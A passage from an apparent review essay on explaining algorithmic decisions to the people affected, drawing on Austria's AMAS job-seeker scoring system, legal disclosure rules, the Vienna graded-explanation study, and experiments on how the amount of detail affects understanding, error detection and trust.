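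Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the delay covers only Chapter III, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* applies the new date to all high-risk systems on the list. Article 86 concerns only those systems, so the right may be delayed too. A public office would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

If the earlier date applies, people could have a right to ask about high-risk systems for 16 months before organisations have to tell them that such a system is involved in a decision about them. The duty to tell them is in Article 26, which is part of Chapter III.

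### Public records and notices on decisions

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard instead uses records that each describe one algorithmic tool at two levels of detail. The government first published the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. Tier 1 is a short, plain-language summary of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 covers responsibility, the tool's place in decision-making, its technical design, its data, and the risks. Tier 1 therefore covers context, and Tier 2 covers all four Vienna categories.

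Both tiers are public, so journalists and researchers can read the second without giving a reason. Because the record is public, it contains nothing about individual decisions. A job-seeker could learn from it how an office uses its scores in general, but would have to ask the office about her own score.

France requires authorities to give some information about their algorithms automatically and more on request. State and colleagues name France and Hungary as countries that have expressly introduced a right to an explanation. When a French authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must say so on the decision. The person affected can then ask how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, where the data came from, and how it weighted them in their case. Larger authorities must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online.

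| Rules | What people get without asking | What they get on request |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for automated decisions | The existence of such decisions, their logic in general and their consequences | Their own data, and an explanation of how the organisation used it |
| AI Act, for listed high-risk systems | The fact that the organisation uses such a system on them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
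| French administrative law | A notice on the decision, and the general rules online | The data, weights and steps in their own case |
| UK recording standard | A short and a detailed public record | Nothing further |

The French notice reaches people when they have a reason to ask, unlike a general privacy notice given months earlier. It would have suited AMAS well, because it also applies when an official makes the final decision.

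### Letting the impact decide

Instead of fixing one rule for every system, a legislator could make the trigger depend on what a decision does to people. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, report a proposal by the legal scholar Céline Castets-Renard for predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. She takes over the four impact levels of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making:

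- If a decision has no impact on the individual, a general public explanation is enough.
- If the impact is moderate, the authority explains the decision on request.
- If the impact is high or very high, the authority always supplies an explanation together with the decision.

Canada's directive, as first issued in 2019, graded explanations in much the same way, from a page of common questions on a website to an explanation with every refusal. This approach is appealing because someone with a lot to lose should be able to learn the reason for a decision without knowing the law, and an office need not send letters about decisions that change nothing.

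The impact is hard to rate. A 49-year-old who misses a chance to retrain may never get another realistic one, which suggests a high rating for AMAS. But AMS could rate the impact as moderate, arguing that people in group C kept access to most support measures. Canadian departments assess their own systems with a standard questionnaire and have to publish the results, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

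Who gets an explanation also depends on whether the rule is based on the system or on the result. If AMS had explained scores only to people it had refused something, a woman wrongly placed in group A would have received no explanation, because nobody would have refused her a course.

### People who do not know to ask

The main objection to on-request explanations is that they favour people who already know what to ask for. A job-seeker who has studied law will find Article 15, write the letter and wait up to a month for the reply. Someone who reads German poorly, or is afraid of annoying the counsellor, may sign the support agreement without asking for an explanation. Even participants in the Vienna interviews overlooked some topics, although an attentive researcher was with them.

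Defenders of progressive disclosure can reply that the base level should list what else is available. This helps if the labels are concrete. Harald learns more from "Why can't I get a retraining course?" than from "Further information on group C". But a list doesn't help people who don't recognise their own problem in it or who are afraid to ask.

Others can also ask on a person's behalf, as epicenter.works did with AMS. Advice centres and journalists can request global explanations, and the UK's public records make this easier. They can request an explanation of Harald's own score only if he comes to them first.

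Giving everyone the full explanation would also be unfair. A forty-page document favours confident readers too, and an office that hands one out can claim to have informed people who never got past the first page. This is a fair reason not to disclose everything at once, but it does not justify leaving out the facts that would tell people they have a reason to ask. For example, a job-seeker who does not know about the score cannot request an explanation of it.

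The base-level explanation should therefore include the existence of the score, what the person may lose and how to object. It is less clear whether the reasons for an individual's score should also be given at once. Miller's argument favours waiting until the person asks, but Harald would have had to decide during the interview whether to have a disagreement noted in his support agreement. AMS could hardly have objected that telling him was too much work, because the software already gave counsellors the reasons for every classification.

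## What happened when novices used the graded explanations

In the Vienna study, 43 AI novices used the 36 sheets to work through Harald's case and decide whether an employment office should introduce AMAS. *Deliberative XAI* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *Better Together?*, examines how such explanations help people who read them alone or in a group. Twelve participants therefore had individual interviews, and the other 31 worked in eight focus groups of three to five.

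All participants had the same sheets, divided into the same levels. Nobody received all 36 sheets at once or only the base level, so the study can't show whether people learn more from graded explanations than from ungraded ones. Its evidence on grading comes from what participants requested, what they said about the levels and where they got stuck.

### How the sessions ran

The researchers recruited participants aged 28 to 76 through civil society organisations, an employment agency and their own contacts. Four focus groups consisted mainly of domain experts such as job trainers and personnel counsellors. Two consisted of current and former job-seekers, and two of the general public. Eleven of the 12 people interviewed individually had a university degree, compared with 15 of the 31 in focus groups.

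Each session began with the mock newspaper article about AMAS. Participants then voted yes or no on introducing the system and used five-point scales to rate how well they understood it and how certain they were of their vote. They repeated the vote and both ratings at the end.

| Step | Focus groups | Single interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the sheets and requesting more | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
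| Four tasks about Harald | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Joint decision on introducing AMAS | 10 minutes | None |

The tasks were multiple-choice questions about whether Harald could correct his data, which group AMAS would put him in, what support he would get and whether he could appeal. Participants could keep reading and requesting sheets while they answered, and the groups could discuss their answers. Afterwards the investigator asked everyone how they had used the explanations.

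### What people requested and what influenced them

Context was the only category from which every group and every participant requested sheets. Apart from the sheets needed for the tasks, the four most requested were all about context and covered the political background, ethical standards, support for minorities and the involvement of the people affected. The next four were about usage, including the harm done by wrong classifications and automation bias (people's tendency to follow a computer's recommendation without checking it). Participants requested fewer sheets about data.

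At the end, participants ticked as many categories as they liked for each of two questions: which had helped them understand the system, and which had influenced their vote. Group members found all four categories about equally helpful but named system details most often as an influence. On both questions, people interviewed individually chose data less often than the other three categories, which they chose about equally often.

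People asked most about context but gave system details more credit for their decisions, probably because the most striking system details were already on the base sheets, where nobody had to request them. One of these sheets, which compares the invented job-seekers Schifteh and Martin, started arguments in two groups. Another gives the rough weights, which one manager called "the central point, the basis of the whole system". A count of requests therefore measures what people still wanted after reading the base level, and an office that used it to decide what to put there could remove the sheets that mattered most.

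The low interest in data is also hard to interpret. One job-seeker read the base sheets on data, felt informed enough and moved on, and compared this to how people treat data protection notices. Another participant assumed that the GDPR covered whatever was important. Some groups read the categories in order and so spent more time on data, which came first. A short base explanation can satisfy people who would have cared about the details, so a low number of requests doesn't show that people had learned all they needed.

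### Results of the four tasks

People interviewed alone answered about 3.2 of the four questions correctly on average, and people in groups about 2.2. Two questions had two possible answers and two had three, so guessing every time would get about 1.7 right on average. One group of job trainers and their colleagues got nearly everything right. Without that group, the average for group members drops to about 1.8, hardly better than guessing.

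Guessing is only a rough baseline, because common sense sometimes led people to the wrong answer. One job-seeker, asked whether Harald could appeal, reasoned that you can always object and go to court somewhere. Schmude and colleagues also noticed several participants answering by intuition instead of looking for the relevant sheet. Still, the result is poor for material meant to prepare people to judge the system. Nobody took a test before reading the sheets, so it is also unclear how much of the 3.2 in single interviews came from the explanations.

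Schmude and colleagues think people did better alone mainly because they could concentrate. Many people interviewed alone worked out Harald's exact chance of employment, but none of the eight groups did, not even those with graduates in relevant professions, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation. But people interviewed alone also had 40 minutes for reading and the tasks, while groups had 30 because the last ten went to the joint decision. Ten extra minutes could make a large difference to someone working through a formula. The 31 group scores are also not independent, since members talked to each other and one well-informed person could raise everybody's score.

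The question about Harald's group has another weakness, which is that the accepted answer, "low", is based only on the short-term forecast. A participant who noticed both forecasts in the newspaper article might have hesitated over a question that others answered at once.

### Where the levels helped

Participants liked choosing what to read. One said it made them feel in control, and others said it gave them a direction or a good reason to skip a category. Those with a strong interest in a subject could pursue it as far as the material went. In individual interviews, participants often asked for everything on context or for all the third-level sheets in a category, and some read as many sheets as a whole group did.

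Separate sheets also let groups split the reading by category or priority. Members then swapped sheets, read passages aloud and corrected one another. In a group of staff and volunteers from a civil society organisation, one member thought AMAS would rate Harald's chances as medium, while another, a deputy manager, thought it would rate them as low. Someone objected that he was male and an Austrian citizen. The deputy manager pointed out that both counted as zero, so they could not make up for his knee problems and gaps in employment. The first member then changed the answer to low, the accepted answer, which the group had reached using only the rough weights.

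Two groups of domain experts and one group of job-seekers suggested that their job agency use a similar format to teach people about AI. This is encouraging, but participants might have said the same about 36 well-organised sheets handed out together, since colours, short answers and an overview of the questions would make those easy to share too. To find out what the levels contribute, the researchers would have to give some people all the sheets at the start and compare their task results with those of people who have to ask for them.

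### Where the levels got in the way

A group of managers from a civil society organisation could not calculate Harald's score because they had not requested the exact weights. The overview listed the question, and they could have requested the weights at any time, but people under time pressure may not stop to check which sheet they are missing.

Some participants said the information most important to them was on the third level. For instance, a third-level context sheet explains that job-seekers cannot contest the system's decision. A job trainer called this "a no-go", and members of three other groups also named it as important. This fact was also the answer to one of the four tasks. It could change someone's vote, and Harald would urgently need it, but the design put it on the level furthest from the base.

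Schmude and colleagues write that they intended the higher levels to be more detailed and more difficult, and that dividing the material this way requires a subjective choice. Yet the sentence about appeals is short and easy to understand. It seems to be on the third level because it goes further into the topic than the earlier sheets.

Participants also complained about the amount of material. They called the explanations "too much", "confusing" and "at first overwhelming", and just knowing how many sheets there were seems to have put some people off. Half of those in single interviews felt stressed by the time limit. A social centre manager said this was just like work, where there is never time to read about anything new. One training counsellor felt that when people divide the reading and each pick out the most important points, nobody learns about the system as a whole.

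But the difficulty was not always a fault of the sheets. A retired participant found the material complex but said it needed to be. The researchers deliberately set a time limit to make people choose and work together, so some of the stress came from the experiment. A job-seeker could take the sheets home and read them without that limit.

### The job-seekers who gave up

The explanations worked worst for the people AMAS would have scored. In both groups of job-seekers, members mostly read alone or stopped reading, and rarely discussed what they found. They had trouble with the language and the amount of text. One compared the sheets to letters from the court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand ..."

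This group also had the clearest failure to correct a mistake. Two members thought Harald could appeal. The third had read the relevant sheet and told them he couldn't, because the necessary legal basis was missing. The investigator asked the two whether they wanted to change their answers, and they did not. Schmude and colleagues suggest that the two may not have believed the sheet or the third member, or may have found the correction embarrassing.

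Several things could have caused the breakdown. The members of these two groups did not know one another and showed little interest in labour policy. By contrast, the deputy manager who kept correcting her colleagues already had their trust. The researchers recommend starting with a simple joint task to help strangers work together. That may help a focus group, but a job-seeker at home with an official letter has no group to rely on, and clearer wording would help her more. Counsellors in three other groups said their clients would need the explanations in simple language.

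Schmude and colleagues conclude that designers should develop explanations together with decision subjects. The team has since moved closer to this, though with social counsellors rather than job-seekers. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (2026), listed on Schmude's publications page, the same four researchers and Daniel Pahr worked with counsellors in three stages to design an interface meant to help them understand and contest the decisions of a welfare fraud detection system. If the interface works, people who struggle with explanatory texts could benefit from it through a counsellor.

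In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) address the content of explanations instead. They argue that decision subjects also need normative information and propose four principles and two example designs for presenting it. The paper is a proposal, so it does not show whether job-seekers like those in the two groups would find justifications easier to use than the Vienna sheets.

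### Changed votes

Before the explanations, 14 of the 43 participants wanted AMAS introduced, and afterwards 13 did. Thirteen people changed their vote, seven to no and six to yes, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

| Participants | Yes votes before | Joint decision | Yes votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four retirees | 1 | Yes | 4 |
| Four staff and volunteers | 3 | No | 0 |
| Three personnel counsellors and job trainers | 0 | No | 1 |
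| Two business consultants and a retiree | 0 | No | 1 |
| Three current and former job-seekers | 0 | No | 1 |
| Five job-seekers | 4 | No | 3 |
| Four managers and counsellors | 2 | No | 1 |
| Five job trainers and colleagues | 0 | No | 0 |
| Twelve people in single interviews | 4 | None | 2 |

The first two groups had the same material, but their opinions moved in opposite directions. Among the staff and volunteers, the deputy manager first favoured the system but turned against it after reading that it scored men higher than women and counted care duties only for women. Her colleagues had wanted to relieve the office's staff, but found her arguments strong. The retirees read the sheets less closely, and the researchers suspect that some of them voted yes to reach an agreement, perhaps because the system would hardly affect them.

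A group's joint decision also doesn't reliably reflect its members' views. Three of the five job-seekers still wanted AMAS after their group had rejected it. The business consultants and the retiree ran out of time without a consensus, though the results list their decision as no. In three groups, one person switched to yes just after the group decided against the system.

Only two of the 12 people in single interviews changed their vote, compared with 11 of the 31 in groups. Discussion probably contributed to the changes in groups, and 18 group members said it had influenced them. Several people in single interviews said they would have liked a discussion too. Every group had both the sheets and a discussion, so nobody can tell how many votes either would have changed alone.

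### Confidence and self-reported understanding

Confidence in the vote rose for 20 people, stayed the same for 15 and fell for eight. Four of the eight were job-seekers in the two groups that gave up. Only one of the 23 people in the other six groups became less confident. Self-reported understanding rose for 12 people, stayed the same for 20 and fell for 11.

| Self-reported understanding | Confidence rose | Confidence unchanged | Confidence fell |
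|---|---|---|---|
| Rose (12 people) | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Unchanged (20 people) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fell (11 people) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Of the 11 people who felt they understood less, only one was less certain of the vote. This may be rational, because someone who learns that AMAS deducts points for being a woman may be sure that it should be rejected even if they can't follow the formula.

By contrast, the two people who requested the most sheets in single interviews rated their own understanding the same as before, but their confidence fell by two points each. One changed their answer from yes to no, saying that a lot of information was still missing, especially on how much trouble it would be for counsellors to disagree with the system. The other thought that everything depended on how the office introduced AMAS and wanted a three-month pilot. Both seem to have found good reasons for doubt, so higher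 confidence is a questionable measure of a successful explanation.

### Why ratings of understanding hardly rose

In the interviews, participants said the explanations had improved their understanding, but as a group they rated it no higher than before. Schmude and colleagues attribute this contradiction to what they call calibration, in which people compare what they know with the information they believe is available. After the newspaper article, a participant may feel he knows most of what there is to know and give himself a 4. He then reads 15 of the 36 sheets and learns a good deal, but he sees from the overview that he has not read the other 21, so he gives himself a 3.

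They connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works much better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their work as showing that people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail, and then their confidence collapses. A nurse in the Vienna study similarly realised, on reading the sheets, that she or he had "simply assumed a lot of things", and the nurse's rating fell. Ratings also fell for all three people who, according to Schmude and colleagues, learned from the topics and levels what they were still missing.

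But explanations can also produce the illusion. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites research by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it, but then predicted its decisions badly in new cases. According to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), even a scientifically accurate video can lead learners to overestimate what they know, and tasks might help them notice the mistake. The Vienna participants had worked on four tasks before their second rating, so their ratings may have stayed low because they had struggled with Harald's case, regardless of what they thought of the number of sheets.

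A simpler possibility is that many people in the groups did not learn much, which is consistent with their task results. Calibration is a more convincing explanation for the single interviews, where people answered most of the questions correctly but were as likely to lower their ratings as to raise them.

Politeness may also have played a part. The investigator's first question about understanding was how the explanations had helped, so it would have been awkward to reply that they hadn't. Group members gave their ratings anonymously on colour-coded forms, and may have been more frank there.

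Some individual ratings don't fit any of these accounts well. A job-seeker in one of the groups that gave up called the language very difficult, yet reported a three-point increase in understanding, one of the largest. Participants in the experiment reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) also could not correctly judge how much they knew. Even those who had understood an explanation often drew conclusions it did not support. Self-reported understanding is therefore a weak measure, whether it rises or falls.

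The calibration account is also too flexible, because a higher rating can count as better understanding, a lower one as a stricter standard, and an unchanged one as a mixture of the two. To make it easier to test, Schmude and colleagues propose also asking people how much information they feel they have about the system. If the account is right, people whose ratings fall should also feel they have seen only a small part of what is available.

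Researchers could also ask people at the end how well they had understood the system at the start. Someone whose standard has become stricter should rate their initial understanding lower than they did at first. A short test before and after reading would show whether the person had learned anything.

The team's claims have become more cautious. In the 2024 version, Schmude and colleagues wrote that the explanations had "improved or calibrated" participants' understanding. In the 2026 journal article, they emphasise the setting instead. They report that people could concentrate better alone, while groups made sense of the explanations together but depended heavily on how their members got on.

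## What experiments show about giving more or less detail

Unlike the Vienna study, some experiments have compared different amounts of detail by giving randomly chosen groups different explanations of the same system. These experiments varied detail in different ways. Some showed people the model's calculation, while others added features, used longer texts, made the explanation more truthful or covered more subjects. They also looked for different effects, and a person can get better at predicting what a system will do without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

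Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used simple models or hand-written rules. Their results apply poorly to chatbots but reasonably well to AMAS, which was also a simple model.

### Tested understanding

The experiment closest to the AMAS case is about university admissions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) recruited 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and told them that an algorithm decided who could join a master's programme. The algorithm was a linear model that weighed 15 attributes of an applicant, such as test scores, and sorted applicants into four groups from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

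A control group saw only a list of the attributes, and the other participants used one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces showed the workings as a bar chart, in which the weighted attributes added up to the result and lines marked the borders between the groups. Two let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while the other two only let them browse finished profiles.

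Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. In some questions the researchers hid an attribute's name, because most people would guess that better grades help even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm. The paper's regression results imply these averages:

| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
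|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profile, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profile, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Scores improved most when people could change the details of a profile, but this took them more than four extra minutes. Showing the workings helped less. Cheng and colleagues report that it raised scores by about one question, but the averages differ by only 0.8 questions for fixed profiles and 0.6 for adjustable ones. They seem to have reached the higher figure by counting the control group among the people who could not see the workings. They also state that all four interfaces improved scores significantly, although their table shows no significant gain for fixed profiles with hidden workings.

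People who saw the workings did not feel they understood the algorithm much better, which fits the calibration account of the Vienna ratings. Participants with more technical experience, by contrast, rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. Those with a university degree answered about one more question correctly, but the researchers found no sign that any interface worked better for them than for other participants.

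Even the best group got more than a third of the answers wrong, although each correct answer earned a bonus. None of the participants was waiting for a university's decision. The quiz covered only what the Vienna scheme calls system details, so a job-seeker could pass it and still not know how to get a wrong entry corrected.

In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) obtained a weaker result when they added more topics to an explanation. Their 80 participants used an interface that set a price for car insurance and showed how each piece of information affected it. Some versions also explained how to read the explanation, why insurers care about each feature, and which outside factors matter. For example, they told people that the insurer collects some personal details without using them to set the price. Some versions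 let people rearrange the features and see how other answers would change the price.

The added context made people more satisfied, but its effect on tested understanding fell just short of statistical significance. Letting people explore also raised satisfaction, and combining the two brought no further improvement. An insurer measuring only satisfaction would have concluded that both additions worked.

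However, the experiment may have been too small. If the researchers divided people equally, they compared 40 who had the context with 40 who did not. A comparison of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is a fairly large effect for a few paragraphs of text. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2021) had found tentative evidence that context improves understanding in an online pilot, described in *Contextualising local explanations for non-expert users*.

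The two experiments also gave participants different amounts of information to start with. Cheng's control group had only a list of attributes. Bove's participants could apparently all see how each feature affected the price, so they probably had less left to learn about the calculation. Schmude and colleagues' base sheets already gave rough weights, so an experiment using those sheets would be more like Bove's than Cheng's.

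### Speed and accuracy of use

An explanation can also be correct and still take too long to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied what slows people down. They invented a system that recommends food and medicine to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each explanation was a list of rules, such as which foods suit a grumpy alien on a rainy day. Participants read the rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, then checked whether the recommendation followed.

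Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, adding two tasks in which participants worked out a recommendation themselves and decided whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact changed. Mostly the same people ran both experiments, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

The table gives the average change in response time for people who answered correctly. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

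| Change to the explanation | 2018 experiment | 2019 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds slower | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds slower |
| One more possible item in each rule's result | 1.3 to 1.7 seconds slower | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds slower |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds slower | About 6 seconds slower |
| Concepts spelled out in the rules instead of defined separately | 12 to 15 seconds faster | 8 to 13 seconds faster |
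| One more repetition of the same condition | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds slower | No clear effect |

New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. People were faster when the rules spelled out a condition each time it came up than when the rules defined it separately, though the researchers had expected the opposite. A sheet about AMAS might therefore be easier to use if it said "in work on at least 75% of days in the past four years" wherever this mattered, instead of defining "steady employment" at the top. This applies best to a text that people consult once. A counsellor who handles scores every day would soon learn the term and might prefer it.

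Accuracy changed much less than speed. In the 2018 experiment, it tended to fall as the list of rules grew and to rise slightly with new concepts. In 2019, none of the changes to the explanation had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. An office with ten minutes per interview could not count on having that extra time.

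The type of question mattered more. People were less accurate when they had to decide what would happen if a fact changed than when they worked out a recommendation from scratch. A job-seeker faces the harder kind of question when she wonders whether a course would move her into another group. The result suggests that an office should work out such answers for her as well as giving her the rules.

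Both experiments excluded people who failed the practice questions. In 2019 the team recruited 900 participants and analysed data from 367. The team wanted to remove people who were rushing for the money, but the rule would also have removed careful people who found the task too hard. The results therefore cannot show how long such an explanation would take someone who struggles with official letters.

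*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) covers many more systems and also reports that explanations mostly made people less efficient, because they had more to read.

### Spotting a model's errors

A counsellor who may overrule a score needs to notice when it is wrong. The largest set of experiments on whether seeing the formula helps found that it made errors harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total, all recruited on Mechanical Turk.

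In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York, most of them with help from a linear regression model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted prices. The groups with a model differed only in whether it used two of these facts or all eight, and whether they could see its coefficients. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

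People who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate, because the model's estimates were better than theirs.

The last two flats tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not consider the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who could see the model's coefficients, including the one for bathrooms, stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, produced the same result.

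In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. The researchers could then measure how far the model's advice moved them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Presenting the hidden model's predictions as those of a human expert made no difference either. This time, people had already looked at each flat without the distraction of a formula, and those who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the overpriced flats.

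The fourth experiment tested whether people had overlooked the odd flats because they had too much to take in. All 800 participants had the two-feature model, and half saw a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the price less than people who did not see them, but with the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

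Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. They also point out that in the first two experiments, people found the model with eight visible coefficients hardest to predict, followed it least on ordinary flats and made the largest errors themselves when using it. The team had not planned this comparison, but the result fits the idea that too many figures can do harm.

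Overload is a less convincing explanation for the fourth experiment, where the visible model had only two features and people had just two figures and a starting price to take in. Seeing a calculation on the screen may instead have made the result look well founded, so people stopped checking it. The warning would have helped under this explanation too, because it told people exactly what to look at. The experiment shows that the harm is real and that a warning can remove it, but not what causes the harm.

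The participants earned a flat fee and had no particular knowledge of the New York property market. Job counsellors know their field and might notice an odd case without help. AMS gave its counsellors the reasons for every classification, but these experiments don't support the assumption that this would have helped them catch mistakes. Asking counsellors for their own assessment before showing them the score may work better. The software could also flag unusual cases, such as a man who had a gap in employment because he was caring for his mother, but only if someone had recorded the reason.

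The researchers also suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, as an on-request explanation, but they did not test this. They add that visible workings have other uses. Their own study is an example, since they could construct the trap flats only because they had read the coefficients and seen how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. Someone with time to check a formula for systematic faults, such as a journalist or an auditor, is in a different position from a counsellor with the next client waiting.

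### Trust

The best-known evidence for a medium amount of detail comes from an online course. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 learners whose fellow students had graded their essays. Software then adjusted each grade to account for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Learners needed the grades for a certificate.

Each learner saw one of three explanations with the grade. The shortest said only that the grade came from their peers. The medium one added a paragraph on how and why the software adjusted grades. The longest also listed the original grades and how the software had changed them. Learners had graded their own essays beforehand, and Kizilcec classed them as disappointed if the grade they received was more than two points below their own. He then measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

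| Explanation | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than the others did with the short and long explanations, but this gap disappeared with the medium one. About two-fifths of the narrowing from the short to the medium version came from lower trust among learners who were not disappointed. Across all learners, the amount of explanation had no significant effect. A medium amount may therefore be best, but only for people with a disappointing result. Springer's E-meter experiment showed a similar split between surprised and satisfied users.

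The three versions also differed in content as well as length. The medium text both described the adjustment and justified it as a way to make grading fairer. The long version added figures that could give a learner new grounds for complaint, such as an original grade higher than the final one. Kizilcec suggests that these figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the result. The study had only about 34 learners per version, split further by whether they were disappointed, and Kizilcec calls for repeating it in other settings.

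As with the E-meter, a loss of trust is not a failure if people have learned something true about the system, though an employment office could easily use this result to argue for telling people less.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied whether an explanation was true. Their 286 participants first marked 15 tweets as offensive or harmless without help, then judged them again with advice from a program that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. For some people the program highlighted the four words that had mattered most to its decision. Others saw four random words highlighted, or none.

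In the questionnaire, people's trust depended mainly on how often the program was right, and no kind of explanation increased it. For the program with 76% accuracy, random highlights lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while truthful ones made no difference. For the most accurate program, people reported slightly more trust when it gave no explanation.

The researchers also counted how often people gave up a correct answer to agree with a wrong one from the program. With the most accurate program, this happened in 36% of possible cases among people who saw truthful highlights, 17% among those who saw random ones, and 6% among those who saw none, even though this last group had reported the most trust.

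Because the program was right 97% of the time, each participant had about one chance to be misled by it. Each version had roughly 30 participants, so the percentages are based on a few dozen decisions, and Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural measure as ambiguous. The risk is still worth taking seriously, because the explanations that misled people were the truthful ones. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Adrian Bussone and colleagues that found a similar result for medical software. Very detailed explanations made people trust the software more but also rely on it too much, while short explanations or none had the opposite effects.

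In Cheng's admissions experiment, by contrast, none of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Several participants objected to any machine deciding admissions. One wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person, which no explanation of the formula could replace. An institution should therefore not expect people to accept a system's use because they understand it better.

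*Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) reports an experiment with 170 people. Participants who could interact more with the explanations reported more trust and rated the explanations as better and more effective. Presentation style had no overall effect. These results are all ratings, so they do not show whether people made better choices.

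In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people judged its accuracy better. The models they used are now several generations old, but the effect may well persist because it depends on how people read. The 2020 review of decision support also mentions an older experiment in which long and confident explanations were the most persuasive. If a counsellor asks a chatbot about a client, a full page of reasons does not by itself show that the answer is right.

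### Preference and personality

If people differ enough, no single amount of detail will suit everyone. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) studied how personal characteristics affect people's perception of a recommender system that offered explanations at three levels of detail. They recommend fitting explanations to each user's context. In a companion study, *Explaining User Models* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2022), 31 people tried the different levels of detail. In an earlier experiment by Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, people's perception of the levels also depended on what the explanation was about. An office might therefore need to set the amount of detail separately for data, system details, usage and context.

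These studies are weak grounds for sorting job-seekers by personality. A researcher who compares several traits, levels and ratings among 31 participants will probably find some link by chance. Each participant also tried all the levels, which makes comparisons more precise but lets people judge one version against another. Someone who has just seen the advanced level may find the basic one thin, even if it would have satisfied them by itself. And the studies measured what people thought of the explanations, which may not match what they learned.

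Ratings can still depend a great deal on personal characteristics. In the 2021 experiment on interactivity, people who described themselves as rational decision-makers rated the system as more transparent, effective and trustworthy. This trait was more strongly associated with trust than interactivity was. Such people may read explanations more carefully or give higher ratings in general.

*Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 124 papers with 158 user studies of explanations in recommender systems to find out who had taken part and which personal characteristics made a difference. The studies' methods differed too much to combine the results statistically, and participants often did not represent the people who use such systems. Many of these experiments recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, who are on average younger and better paid than the population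 of their country, according to research cited in the survey. They therefore differ from many of the people who would fall into AMAS's group C.

They also mention a music recommender experiment in which people were poor at judging which kind of justification would persuade them most. Asking job-seekers how much detail they like is sensible and considerate, but their answers may not identify the explanation that helps them most.

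### Why the results conflict

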